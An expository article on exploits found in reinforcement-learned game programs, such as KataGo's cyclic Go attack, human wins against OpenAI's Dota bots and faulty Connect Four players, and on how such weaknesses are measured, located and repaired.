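# Automated repair of exploits in learned game-playing policies

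## Learned policies, exploits and what a repair must achieve

Programs trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error, with a reward for winning) play Go, chess and several other games better than any human. Some of these programs still lose repeatedly to a much weaker player who uses one odd tactic. Such a tactic is an exploit, meaning a repeatable way to beat a program through a specific weakness. A repair is any change to the program meant to remove the exploit. Automated repair uses software for some or all of the work, from finding the weakness to checking the fix. The best-documented exploit is the cyclic attack in Go, which captures a ring-shaped group of stones that the program wrongly treats as safe. Other cases come from poker and the video game Dota 2.

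### How self-play produces a policy

A program's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each situation. In most current systems the policy is a neural network, a function with thousands to many millions of adjustable numbers (its weights) that takes the situation as input and outputs a probability for each action. Self-play sets these weights without human examples. The program plays copies of itself, and training adjusts the weights to make the actions that worked more likely.

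The standard method for board games is AlphaZero, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. They started from random weights and supplied only the rules. AlphaZero's network has two outputs, which many papers treat as two networks. The policy network gives each legal move a probability, which is roughly a first guess at which moves are worth considering. The value network estimates the final result from the current position, from −1 (certain loss) to +1 (certain win).

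Neither output looks ahead. That is the job of the tree search, which grows a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Each pass walks down from the current position, adds a new position at the bottom, runs the network on it, and averages the resulting value into all the moves that led there. At every fork the search follows the move c with the highest

V(c) + k · P(c) · √N / (1 + N(c))

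Here V(c) is the average value found so far beneath move c, P(c) is the probability the policy network gives c, N(c) is the number of times the search has tried c, N is the total of these counts over all moves from that position, and k is a constant. The first term favours moves that have turned out well. The second favours moves that the policy network rates highly and the search has barely tried. A program's number of visits is the number of positions it examines before it moves, and more visits usually mean stronger play.

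After each game, training moves the value network's estimate towards the actual result and the policy network towards the moves the search visited most. It minimises (z − v)² − Σ π log p, plus a small penalty on large weights, where z is the result, v is the value estimate, π is the distribution of the search's visits over moves and p is the policy network's distribution. The search normally picks better moves than the policy network alone, so each round trains the network to imitate a slightly stronger player, and the next round of games starts from the updated network. KataGo, the open-source Go program used in most research on exploits, follows this recipe with many refinements. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) reports that KataGo's main run took 19 days on at most 28 graphics processors and produced 4.2 million games.

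A learned policy can play without search. For example, OpenAI Five, a team of five networks that plays Dota 2, chooses actions directly from its observations. OpenAI (2018) had it play the equivalent of 180 years of games a day. It played 80% of these games against its current self and 20% against past versions to avoid what the company called "strategy collapse".

### What self-play leaves out

A network can learn only from positions that come up in its training games, and self-play covers those positions unevenly. Trudeau and Bowling (2023), in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, point out that AlphaZero starts every game from the opening position and samples its moves at random only for the first few turns, then plays whichever move the search visited most. Most of the variety therefore comes early, and positions deep in the game appear mainly if they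 lie near lines the current policy already prefers.

In self-play, both players use the same network and so share the same errors. If the network wrongly rates a certain kind of group as safe, neither side has a reason to attack it, and the game that would have exposed the mistake is not played. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) observe in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that self-play tends to find the easy exploits and train them away, leaving those that are hard to find by chance. Wu, KataGo's developer, has estimated that large rings of the vulnerable kind arise naturally in probably fewer than one game in a thousand.

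That rarity does no harm against ordinary opponents, but an attacker can choose the situation. The positions seldom occur in games between humans, yet *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023), by the research group FAR AI, notes that a straightforward strategy creates them reliably. Search may not fix the problem, because it averages the value network's estimates. If those estimates are wrong for a whole class of positions, extra visits help only once the tree is deep enough for the error to show on the board.

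One could reasonably have expected better. Idealised forms of self-play provably converge to a strategy that nobody can exploit, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. But the proofs concern procedures that real training only approximates, and the approximation leaves gaps even in nearly finished networks. Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero*, measured how far a program's value estimates diverged from the actual result between a given position and the end of the game. For most positions the gap was close to zero; badly misjudged ones were rare. When they continued training a strong network for Go on a small 9×9 board and started some games from the misjudged positions, its win rate against KataGo rose from 69.3% to 78.2%. Ordinary AlphaZero training brought no improvement, and neither did restarting from past positions picked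 uniformly. (That is a gain in strength against one opponent, and it leaves open how easily a dedicated attacker could beat the result.)

OpenAI saw the same gap in Dota. Its first one-on-one agent beat scripted bots in March 2017 but struggled against people. It began to beat people after OpenAI randomised the units' health, speed and starting level during training, which exposed the agent to less familiar situations.

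### Measuring the worst case

Exploitability puts a number on how badly a policy can do. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, give the standard definition for two-player zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Write v(π, σ) for the average score of policy π against opponent σ. The best response to π is the opponent that makes this score as low as possible. The value of the game, v*, is the score that a perfect player can guarantee against anyone. Then

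exploitability of π = v* − min over σ of v(π, σ)

A perfect policy has exploitability zero. For any other, the figure is what the best response gains beyond the value of the game. (Timbers and colleagues average it over both seats at the table, which makes no difference in a symmetric game.)

Rock-paper-scissors is small enough to work through by hand. A win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, so the value of the game is 0. Suppose a policy plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each. An opponent who always plays paper wins 50% of the games and loses 25%, for an average gain of 0.25 a game. A natural repair is to move the extra weight from rock to scissors, which beats paper.

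| Policy (rock / paper / scissors) | Gain of always rock | Gain of always paper | Gain of always scissors | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 50 / 25 / 25 | 0 | +0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| Repaired: 25 / 25 / 50 | +0.25 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Equal thirds | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The repair removes the known exploit but leaves the policy as exploitable as before. Always playing paper used to win 0.25 a game and now loses 0.25, but always playing rock now wins 0.25. Replaying only the old attack would therefore make the repair look excellent. Only the policy in the third row removes the weakness, and searching for a way to beat paper would not lead to it.

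Elo ratings, the usual measure of playing strength, would not show any of this. The ratings, which Silver and colleagues used to track AlphaZero, turn match results into one number per player, and the difference between two players' numbers predicts the score between them. A rating therefore measures average strength against the opponents in the pool. If those opponents all play each move a third of the time, all three policies in the table score zero on average and earn the same rating.

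A single number per player also cannot represent a cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and exploits produce cycles. Wang and colleagues trained an attacker (a policy trained only to beat one fixed system) that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings but loses to human amateurs, whom KataGo beats. On the Elo scale, the attacker's score against KataGo implies a lead of about 600 points, which would rate it as by far the best Go player in the world.

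Poker provides exact figures for the gap between average and worst-case performance. In Leduc poker, a miniature version of the game, Timbers and colleagues found that a policy trained with an ordinary reinforcement-learning method lost 0.72 a game to a near-perfect player. It would have lost about 2.39 a game to a best response. The near-perfect player avoided mistakes of its own but missed most of the winnings available from its opponent's mistakes.

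Such exact figures exist only for small games. Computing a best response means going through the entire game tree, which is barely feasible for two-player limit hold'em, with its roughly 10¹⁴ decision points, and infeasible for Go, with around 10¹⁷⁰. In large games, researchers instead train an attacker and measure how much it wins. This gives only a lower bound on exploitability, because a successful attacker proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one may just have been a poor attacker. For example, in a simplified two-player hold'em, the attacker trained by Timbers and colleagues found only 69% of the true exploitability of a player who always calls.

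Exploitability is a flawed measure for judging repairs because it ignores how hard a weakness is to find. A strong chess program that loses to one very clever line is exactly as exploitable as a program that always resigns, since a best response beats both every time. Timbers and colleagues therefore suggest also measuring how hard the exploit is to learn, for instance by how much training an attacker needs before it wins. This measure is more useful for Go, where perfect play is out of reach. Some winning line almost certainly exists against any program, so a repair can realistically only make such lines harder to find.

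### What a repair must achieve

Software engineers have an established routine for a similar task, automated program repair. *RGFL* (2026) divides it into three stages, which are locating the fault in the code, generating a patch and validating the patch. Locating the fault comes first because the space of possible edits is enormous. GenProg, an early system described in *On the Role of Fault Localization Context for LLM-Based Program Repair* (2026), generated candidate patches with a genetic algorithm and concentrated on the places that an earlier analysis had ranked as most suspicious. The repaired program should satisfy its specification. In practice, this usually means that it passes a test suite, and a patch can overfit those tests.

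The stages work well enough as a checklist for games. A repairer finds the situations the policy misjudges, proposes new weights, an added rule or a different search, and plays games to test the change. The analogy fails at the locating stage, because a network has no line of code that is the bug. The weights that produce a wrong evaluation of a ring of stones also contribute to correct evaluations of thousands of positions. *Arachne*, a 2019 method for repairing networks, therefore defines a fault as a type of misbehaviour, such as labelling A as B, without reference to a location.

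Some methods rank the neurons most involved in an error. *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents one, and its main worked example compares a faulty network with a clean one. This is possible when the experimenter planted the fault, but when players discover an exploit in the strongest program available, there is no clean copy for comparison.

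Even when a fault's location is known, it can be repaired elsewhere in the network. Crayton (2026), in *Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space*, altered one output of tiny networks that play repeated games, each with 1,218 weights, and asked a language model to repair them. The reference fix changes two weights. The model succeeded in 4 of 18 attempts, each time by changing a single weight and arriving at a different, equally optimal policy. The faults were planted and the networks are far simpler than KataGo, but the results show why a repair has to be judged by how the repaired policy plays.

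Sun and colleagues set two conditions for repairing networks in general. The rate of the faulty behaviour must fall below a chosen threshold, and accuracy on ordinary inputs may drop by no more than a small tolerance. Similarly, a repair to a game-playing policy must stop the exploit, including variants that an opponent could reach by shifting a few stones, and must preserve the policy's strength in ordinary play. A situation that the system handled well before the repair but handles badly afterwards is a regression, and *Large Language Models at the Intersection of Software Engineering and Software Security* (2026) lists regressions among the persistent risks of patches to ordinary software too.

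A third requirement in games is that a repair must not open an easier exploit than the old one, because the opponent chooses the inputs and can do so after seeing the repair. The rock-paper-scissors repair fails this requirement. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, use closely related standards: a Go program should make no game-losing blunder that a human would avoid, and training an attacker to beat it should take a large amount of computing. In their experiments, stopping one fixed attacker was easy, but none of their defences stopped a new attacker trained against the repaired system.

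An early repair of KataGo shows that a repair can meet two of the three demands and fail the third. The first attacker that Wang and colleagues trained, using 20.4 GPU-days of compute, tricked KataGo (playing without search) into passing too early, which ended the game with the attacker ahead on points. They added a rule that forbids KataGo to pass while it still has a legal move outside its own secure territory. The attacker then lost all 1,000 test games. The patched program lost little ordinary strength, winning 456 of 1,000 games against the unpatched one. But when they trained a new attacker against the patched program, it discovered the cyclic attack and won all 1,048 games against that program playing without search.

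The rule had not created this second weakness, since the same attacker also beat the unpatched KataGo. The second exploit took far more compute to find, about 2,223 GPU-days, although part of that went into beating versions that use search, so the two figures are not quite comparable. The repair therefore did fairly well on the third demand. But GPU-days measure only the compute needed to discover an exploit. Once the cyclic attack was known, a human could learn it and beat the program without a computer.

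## Exploits that human players found

People have also found exploits without computer help. The best-documented ones come from Dota 2, in which two teams of five fight across a map with three main paths, called lanes. Each player controls one character, called a hero. Waves of computer-controlled soldiers, called creeps, march down the lanes towards the enemy base, which is defended by towers along the way. A team wins by destroying the Ancient, the main building in the enemy base. A one-on-one version uses a single lane, and a player wins by killing the opposing hero twice or destroying a tower.

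### The one-on-one bot of 2017

OpenAI brought a one-on-one bot to the annual Dota 2 world championship in August 2017. According to OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017), the bot beat six current and former professionals within five days. On the first day it lost one game, to Pajkatt, who had bought a magic wand unusually early. The wand gains charges when the opponent casts spells, and the player can turn those charges into health. Pajkatt lured the bot into a fight and used the wand to heal himself in the middle of it.

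The bot was usually good at judging who would win a fight, but it had never played against an early wand. OpenAI had given the bots a list of a few dozen sets of purchases to use, and the early wand was not on it, so self-play would never have produced the situation. To fix the "Pajkatt bug", OpenAI added the wand to the list and kept training. Three days later another professional, Sumail, pointed out that the bot had learned to cast spells from outside its opponent's view. OpenAI's staff had not known why this would help. A spell cast from out of sight adds no charge to the wand, so the bot had apparently found a way to make the wand less useful.

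Self-play also produced a weakness that week. On the Wednesday, OpenAI tested a new version that played very well but lost a lot of health during the first wave of creeps. This turned out to be bait that tempted copies of the bot into attacking too aggressively. More self-play fixed the problem, because the bot learned to counter the trick. But a professional was due that afternoon, so OpenAI used Monday's version for the first wave and the new one for the rest of the game. The staff finished the combined bot twenty minutes before the professional arrived, and it won 10–0.

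OpenAI also let visitors to the championship try to beat the bot by any means they liked. The visitors played more than 1,000 games and found three kinds of exploit. The oddest was creep pulling. A player walked behind the bot's tower to where the bot's creeps appear, got them to chase, and repeated this with each new wave. Eventually dozens of creeps were following the player around the map while the bot's undefended tower slowly fell.

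Other visitors opened with two items, an orb of venom and a wind lace, which made their hero much faster than the bot's at the start. This let them get a quick first kill, and they then had to use their lead to get a second. Several strong players killed the bot at level 1 by landing three to five razes (bursts of damage at set distances from the hero) in quick succession. These players had ratings of 6,000 to 7,000, on a scale where 58% of players are below 3,000, so this tactic barely counts as an exploit. Creep pulling, by contrast, seems to require more patience than skill. One player tried unsuccessfully to distract the bot with a rush of couriers, the units that deliver items.

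OpenAI wrote that it could fix all three in much the same way as the Pajkatt bug, but added that in the five-player game "such issues aren't exploits at all". This brief remark probably refers to the number of possible situations. One-on-one play has few enough openings that developers can add the missing ones to training as players reveal them. In the full game, drawing creeps away or buying early speed is one ordinary choice among thousands, and it interacts with the choices of nine other heroes. Even the 17 heroes that OpenAI's later bot could play make 6,188 teams of five. Nobody can list all the strange situations in advance, so the bot has to cope with ones it has never seen.

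An earlier repair to the one-on-one bot did not depend on knowing what the bot was getting wrong. When a test player was beating the bot consistently, OpenAI increased the random variation in its training games, and the player started to lose. OpenAI's account gives no win rates for this repair.

### OpenAI Five against the public

The five-player bot, OpenAI Five, lost to two professional teams at the 2018 championship. OpenAI then planned to train the bot further, fix bugs and remove the last hand-written rules from its play. By April 2019 the bot had received eight times as much training compute, and OpenAI (2019) reported that it won 99.9% of games against the 2018 version. It then beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. OG had gone in looking for weaknesses, and The Register (2019) quotes one of its players, Johan Sundstein, on the plan for the first game: "We just had to split them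 up and exploit their flaws." OG lost that game and did worse in the second.

Two games are too few to search for an exploit, so OpenAI opened the bot to the public from 18 to 21 April, explicitly to find out how exploitable it was. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) report in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the bot played 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams and lost 42, to 29 different teams, a win rate of 99.4%. This slightly overstates the bot's performance, because it counts as wins 3,140 games that people abandoned, some before play had started. The bot lost about 1% of the other 4,117 games.

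The first human win came after 459 games and just over six hours, according to GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*. The winner was Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* points out that OpenAI had switched off the bot's learning, so anything that worked once could work again. Players compared notes on Reddit and Discord, much as the poker professionals who faced the program Libratus in 2017 pooled what they noticed about its play.

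ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* describes how one team beat OpenAI Five ten times in a row, about a quarter of all the bot's losses. The players spread out over the lanes and attacked buildings, a tactic called split-pushing, and avoided the large group fights on which the bot relied. They also killed the bot's creeps before the creeps reached their base. Buildings in Dota take much less damage when no enemy creeps are nearby, so the bot's heroes could do little damage there on their own. The team used invisibility to escape ambushes, or to hit a building and get away. They also bought items that do extra damage to buildings, because the bot was slow to defend its Ancient once they had exposed it.

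This way of winning was repeatable but not easy. The 115 players who beat the bot had an average rating of 6,500, and the teams with at least one win won only 24% of their games. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, told GamesBeat that the community had catalogued every weakness and found none of the easy exploits that work on hand-programmed bots. These figures mostly support his claim, although four days is a short time to search for exploits.

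Brockman thought more training could teach the bot to deal with invisibility. He was less hopeful about its hand-written parts, which he called "a clear weakness that won't change with training". During the public matches, nadipity and other members of OpenAI's team confirmed on Reddit that fixed scripts still chose the bot's consumable items and moved items in and out of its backpack. Some information also never reached the network. One participant pointed out that the bot walked into Shrapnel, an area where projectiles rain down, because it could not see it, and left only when its health dropped. A team member agreed that such omissions happen. Playing more games does not supply a missing input, though the bot can learn to react to the damage.

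The team had a remedy, similar to the one it used in 2017, for situations that come up too rarely in self-play. The bot seldom discovered that it was worth killing Roshan, a powerful monster that gives a reward to the team that kills it, so OpenAI randomly varied Roshan's health during training to make the discovery easier. The same approach might have worked for invisibility, but OpenAI had announced before the public matches that it was retiring the bot from competition. In May and June 2019, it trained a second bot from scratch that beat OpenAI Five in more than 98% of games, but it did not open this one to the public.

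### How the cyclic attack works

In Go, people learned the exploit from a program that had found it. KataGo came out in 2019, and many amateurs and professionals practised against it and used it to analyse their games. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody exploited its weakness in handling ring-shaped groups until their attacker did in 2022.

The attacker started with random weights and trained only on games against KataGo. When it searched ahead, it chose its own moves with its own network and predicted the replies with KataGo's policy network, so it could plan to exploit KataGo's actual mistakes. A random network would lose almost every game to the strongest KataGo network, so the researchers began with an early version and switched to a stronger one whenever the attacker's win rate passed a threshold. Once the attacker could beat the strongest network, they gradually increased KataGo's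 search, up to 131,072 visits a move. At one point they considered cancelling the training run because the attacker was making no progress, but a few days later it had found a strategy that worked.

In the final tests the attacker used 600 visits a move, and KataGo used up to 10 million:

| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
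| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

More search clearly helps KataGo, but the attacker still wins most of the games when KataGo uses 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

Understanding the attack requires only a few rules of Go. Players take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid. The empty points next to a connected group of stones are its liberties, and a player captures a group by filling its last liberty. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is safe because the opponent can never fill both. A ring of stones around an enemy group can look solid without having two eyes.

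*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an explainer for Go players, gives a recipe for people, and it closely matches what Wang and colleagues' attacker does:

1. Build a small group inside an area that KataGo controls. It should have just enough space to live.
2. Let KataGo surround it. KataGo's stones link up around the small group and form a ring.
3. Surround the ring loosely from the outside, so that it lies between two sets of enemy stones. Stones that looked dead can serve as part of this outer wall.
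4. Fill the ring's liberties one at a time. Counting ahead may suggest that this race is hopeless, but KataGo mostly plays elsewhere, as programs of its kind do when they are far ahead.
5. Close the last escape route and capture the ring. The loss decides the game, provided the attacker has kept enough territory in the rest of the board.

An expert's commentary on one of the attacker's wins shows how slowly this unfolds. KataGo, using 1,600 visits, estimated its chance of winning at over 90% before move 10, and a strong human in its place would also have been well ahead. At move 20 the attacker began a square of four stones that any ordinary player would consider dead. At move 74 it started using them to surround a group of KataGo's stones, and the process took more than a hundred moves. Until move 189 KataGo could have saved those stones with a straightforward move that a person with a few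 months' experience might find. In such games KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture.

KataGo's developer, David Wu, offered an explanation in the discussion below *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. He suspects that the network counts a group's liberties by passing running totals from each stone to its neighbours. This works for a group that branches like a tree, but in a ring the totals can travel around more than once and count the same liberties again, so a group about to be captured appears to have plenty. Wu was more than 70% confident that this was roughly right.

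### From the attacker to people and other programs

Kellin Pelrine, one of the paper's authors, learned the attack by studying the attacker's games. He then used it without computer help against JBXKata005, a custom version of KataGo that had no connection with the authors and was the strongest bot available on the KGS Go server at the time. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games. He also won after giving the bot head starts of three, five and nine stones, although a human professional with nine extra stones would be practically certain to beat anyone. He also beat both KataGo and Leela Zero, another superhuman program, at 100,000 visits per move.

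Pelrine did not have to play precisely. In the nine-stone game he had surrounded the ring by move 141, but his wall had so many holes that the bot could easily have saved itself. It did not, and resigned after move 227. Still, the attack is not for beginners. According to the explainer, Pelrine is a sixth-dan amateur, roughly equal to an international master in chess. The attacker, by contrast, was ranked at about 17 kyu, a novice's level, after playing over 2,300 games against the public on KGS.

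Without further training, the attacker used the same ring trick to win 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, another strong program. These rates are low, but even the best humans almost never beat such programs. Other players have since used the trick by hand to beat ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and the Chinese program FineArt. Wu checked test positions in Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo and found that all three badly misjudge rings, as KataGo does.

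So the programs share the weakness, but the attacking program probably has trouble reaching a position that exposes it, because it learned which moves KataGo would choose on the way to the ring. Another program may choose a different move of nearly equal value and spoil the set-up without detecting the threat. A person who understands the goal can adjust to such a move.

Go programs had shared weaknesses before the cyclic attack, including a complicated corner opening known as Mi Yuting's flying dagger and the ladder, a zigzag chase that can run across the whole board. Developers addressed these with targeted measures. For example, KataGo's network receives a map of the stones that a ladder would capture. In December 2022, KataGo's developers began adding positions with rings of stones to its training to counter the cyclic attack. This stopped the original attacker but not a retrained one.

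### What people and trained attackers contribute

People tend to find tactics that can be described in a sentence, such as buying a wand early or avoiding fights and going for the buildings. Other players can copy such a tactic the same day, and developers can often turn it directly into a change to the training games. People also need very few games to find a way to win. Pajkatt won within three, and the professional MaNa beat DeepMind's StarCraft program AlphaStar in a live game after losing an earlier series to it. But people mostly try ideas based on their experience of the game, which may be why three years of public play against KataGo did not expose its trouble with rings.

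A trained attacker does not share those habits and can play far more games, but it needs a copy of the program to practise on, a lot of computing power, and a target that does not change. Its methods may also work only against that target. The attacker that beat the strongest version of KataGo did poorly against a much earlier and weaker one.

Players cannot use some of the weaknesses that a computer search finds. Wang and colleagues discuss a 2022 study by Lan and others, who made KataGo play badly when it used fewer than 50 visits by adding two specially chosen moves to a position. An opponent could not set this up in a real game, because one of the two moves would have to be a poor move by KataGo.

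The cyclic attacker also missed chances to win. In four of ten losses an expert reviewed, it could have captured the ring at once or with correct play on its next turn, but it let KataGo escape. In some of these games it had predicted that KataGo would not defend, because it modelled KataGo as playing without search. People who use the attack usually close off every escape as soon as they are winning. Pelrine took the idea from the attacker's games but did not rely on KataGo's particular habits. This made the exploit more dangerous, because anyone who plays Go well can now try it on a program whose network they have never seen.

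## Finding the cause of a lost game

A lost game shows that a program has a weakness but seldom where it is. A game of Go can take a few hundred moves, and most of the program's moves may be good even when it loses. To find something a repair can target, a developer identifies the move that lost the game, tries other moves from the same position, and then alters the position to see what triggers the mistake. The developer must also determine which part of the system is at fault. The network may misjudge the position, the search may stop too soon, the reward may have reinforced the wrong behavior, or the code around the network may have replaced a good move with a bad one.

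### Finding the losing move

A drop in the program's own value estimate helps locate an ordinary blunder, because the estimated chance of winning falls within a few moves of the mistake. This does not work for the cyclic attack, because KataGo's estimate often collapses only just before the capture, when it is too late to save the ring. The estimate falls when the search first reaches the capture, and the mistake can lie well before that.

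Researchers can normally use a stronger program to find the mistake in a lost game, but here the strongest programs have the same flaw and may rate the losing move highly. Wang and colleagues instead had an expert player review lost games by hand and mark the last position from which KataGo could still have won with best play on both sides.

Another network can also help if it has trained on such positions. In the pass attack, which tricked KataGo into ending the game early, KataGo's network predicted after its last move that it would win by 134.5 points on average, when it was one move away from losing by 86. The attacker's network estimated the attacker's chance of winning at 98.6%, and the attacker won 98.8% of the games. This shows that a network can learn to judge these positions. Wang and colleagues suspect that KataGo's network failed to learn this because self-play had produced nothing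 like them. The two networks also disagree during the cyclic attack, where the attacker's estimates change slowly while KataGo's sometimes swing wildly. Looking for large gaps between the two networks' estimates might be an easy way to pick out positions for an expert to check.

### Replaying the game with a different move

Counterfactual replay repeats a recorded game up to a chosen position, changes one thing and compares the results. The result is clearest when the new move ends the game immediately, because nobody has to guess how the rest would have gone.

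*LocusRL* (Luan, Xin and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case in Connect Four, where two players drop discs into seven columns and the first to line up four wins. The paper compares two versions of a player built on a small language model. The version trained with an extra reward for individual moves won 65 of 180 games, and the other won 75. The ten games behind the difference all followed the same course, so the result may not mean that the extra reward did harm.

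In those games, the two versions' first 18 moves were identical. Columns 0, 1, 5 and 6 were then open, and playing either column 1 or column 5 would win immediately. The version without the extra reward played column 1. The other version proposed a full column and used up its three attempts, so a fallback rule in the surrounding code played column 0, and that version went on to lose.

Luan and colleagues replayed the recorded moves, replaced the fallback move with a move in a winning column, and checked that the game ended in a win. They certified 20 corrections this way, but all 20 were for the same board, which two trained copies of the player had reached. The replay shows that a better fallback move would have won from that board, but not how often the fallback rule does harm elsewhere or how the player would do in new games with a better rule.

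Two faults also occurred in that position. The language model proposed an illegal move, and the code then picked a bad substitute. A fallback rule that looks for a winning column would fix the second fault but hide the first. The version with the extra reward needed the fallback for 8.2% of its moves, compared with 1.3% for the other version, so the illegal proposals deserve separate attention.

Luan and colleagues then trained seven more pairs of players from different random seeds. The difference in win rate ranged from 17.2 percentage points against the extra reward to 16.7 in its favour, and averaged almost zero. The original gap thus said little about the reward. (These players won fewer than half of their games against fixed opponents in the first batch, and the fault was one in the researchers' own code. Nobody had to discover an exploit in a strong player.)

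### What more search changes

In Go, a developer can also return to the losing position and let the program search for longer. If it then finds the right move, search can make up for the network's error. Comparing win rates at different search settings is less informative, because the attacker predicts KataGo's replies less accurately when KataGo searches more, and KataGo might build fewer rings for unrelated reasons.

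Wang and colleagues therefore took ten positions from games that KataGo had lost at 1,600 visits a move. Each was its last chance to win. They reran the search with more visits and recorded which move came out on top:

| KataGo's visits | Winning move | Inconclusive move | Losing move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
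| 500,000 | 8 | 1 | 1 |

An inconclusive move only postpones the decision, for instance by making a threat that the opponent has to answer.

Search is a nearly complete remedy for the positions in the table, but those positions came from an early version of the attacker, which had trained against opponents using at most 256 visits. Wang and colleagues also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost at 1 million visits. They gave it 1 billion visits for each position, roughly a hundred times what programs use in tournaments with each other, and it still chose a losing move in all five.

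The attacker had apparently learned to set traps that take more moves to complete. In 25 games against KataGo at the lower search setting, the capture came an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to prevent it. In 25 games against KataGo with 10 million visits, the average was 8.4 moves. The root problem is therefore the network's judgement, which search corrects only when the capture is close enough. A repair that only added visits would leave KataGo vulnerable to deeper traps.

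### Why the network misjudges rings

To find out what triggers the error, Wang and colleagues built pairs of positions that differ by a stone or two, one with a complete ring and the other with a broken one. The changes didn't affect the best move or the safety of any group, and they moved the score by at most one point. Many versions of KataGo still evaluated the two positions very differently. David Wu, KataGo's developer, had found the same thing with his own edits: the error disappeared when he broke the ring, even if the group inside remained surrounded. The closed ring itself therefore triggers the error, and a long capturing race or a surrounded group is not enough.

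The same pairs helped locate the error inside the network. Each layer of KataGo's network produces 256 grids of numbers, called channels, with one number for each point on the board. In layer 26, two or three channels differed across the whole board depending on whether the ring was complete. The same channels also differed between the original network and a version that had trained on ring positions. They did not stand out when the ring was already broken and the edit left it broken.

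This is good evidence that the channels respond to rings, but the error may not begin there, since the original and retrained networks already diverge strongly around layer 21. Wang and colleagues suggest layer 26 as a possible place to intervene, but they did not test whether changing the channels improves KataGo's play.

Wu's explanation for why a network learns to misjudge rings is that it counts a ring's liberties more than once. In a forum thread titled *Ars Technica article about go*, he adds that small loops, such as the stones around a single eye, cause no trouble. Large rings are rare, and even where the counting method fails in principle, the group is often safe anyway. Training therefore puts little pressure on the network to learn a harder method that handles rings.

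This explanation combines a claim about the network's design with a claim about its training data. KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer mostly passes information between neighbouring points, which makes neighbour-to-neighbour counting easy to learn. Tseng and colleagues tested the claim about design by training a Go program with a vision transformer, whose layers can connect distant points directly. This program also misjudged rings, even on an 11×11 board, and at 65,536 visits it lost 78% of its games to an attacker adapted to it.

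So convolutions are not necessary for the fault, although Tseng and colleagues say a much deeper transformer might avoid it. They think the most likely remaining cause is self-play, in which both sides share the same errors. A weaker form of Wu's counting explanation could still be true, since a transformer might learn a similar shortcut from similar games.

The claim about data has some direct support. KataGo's developers added ring positions to a few tenths of a percent of its training games, and within two months its estimates for many such positions had changed sharply. But a retrained attacker could still win, so examples at that rate did not teach the network a general rule.

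Some commentators have proposed that KataGo never learned what a living group is and only approximates the idea. A person who knows that two eyes make a group safe can apply this to a group of any shape. The edited positions fit this proposal, because the network's evaluation changed while the group's real status did not. However, KataGo solves most problems about whether a group lives, including ones with surrounded groups inside. It is hard to think of a test that would distinguish a network with no concept of a living group from one whose concept fails on rings. The proposal describes the fault more than it explains it, and Wu's explanation is more useful for a repair because it predicts which positions will cause trouble.

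The fault may also extend beyond rings. Partway through its training, the attacker beat KataGo, which was playing without search, by luring it into building a large group with few liberties that was usually not a ring. The attacker left many single stones around the group that KataGo could have captured. This suggests that the network misjudges liberties more widely, but searching with 4,096 visits stopped the attack almost completely, probably because the capture was usually only a move away.

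A low loss rate can also be misleading here. A much earlier version of KataGo lost to this attack less often than later versions did. The expert who reviewed the games thought the earlier version was no better at detecting the danger, but played more defensive moves when it was ahead, some of which happened to save the group.

### Checking the reward and the surrounding code

Changing one component at a time can show whether that component caused a loss. In 250 games against the pass attacker, KataGo lost the 247 in which it passed and won the three in which it did not. This suggests that passing caused the losses, but KataGo might have lost those 247 games anyway. When Wang and colleagues added the rule against early passing, the attacker lost every game, which confirmed that passing was the cause. The rule did not change the network's estimate that it was far ahead, which had led it to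 pass.

The reward needs a similar test, which Luan and colleagues ran in Connect Four. They trained players from the same starting weights with three different rewards and played 180 games with each kind, 60 for each of three random seeds:

| Reward during training | Games won | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Result of the game only | 103 | 57.2% |
| Result plus a rule-based reward for individual moves | 84 | 46.7% |
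| Result plus the same reward with its sign reversed | 5 | 2.8% |

Reversing the sign of the added reward ruined the players in all three runs, so training did respond to it. But the reward did not help with the correct sign. Players that received it did worse in two runs and equally well in the third, which is too little evidence to say that it does harm. A developer who checked only whether the reward affected learning would have concluded that it helped.

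An earlier control of the same kind was less informative. It ran for only five training updates and could easily have missed a harmful reward. The players with the reversed reward won 38.7% of their games, slightly more than the others.

Luan and colleagues also checked whether the language-model players had been trained as designed. The extra reward came from a stored table of 9,954 scores that another language model had produced. About 80% of the scores had the right sign, but 556 of 3,444 avoidable mistakes had a positive score. Fewer than half of the lookups during training found a score.

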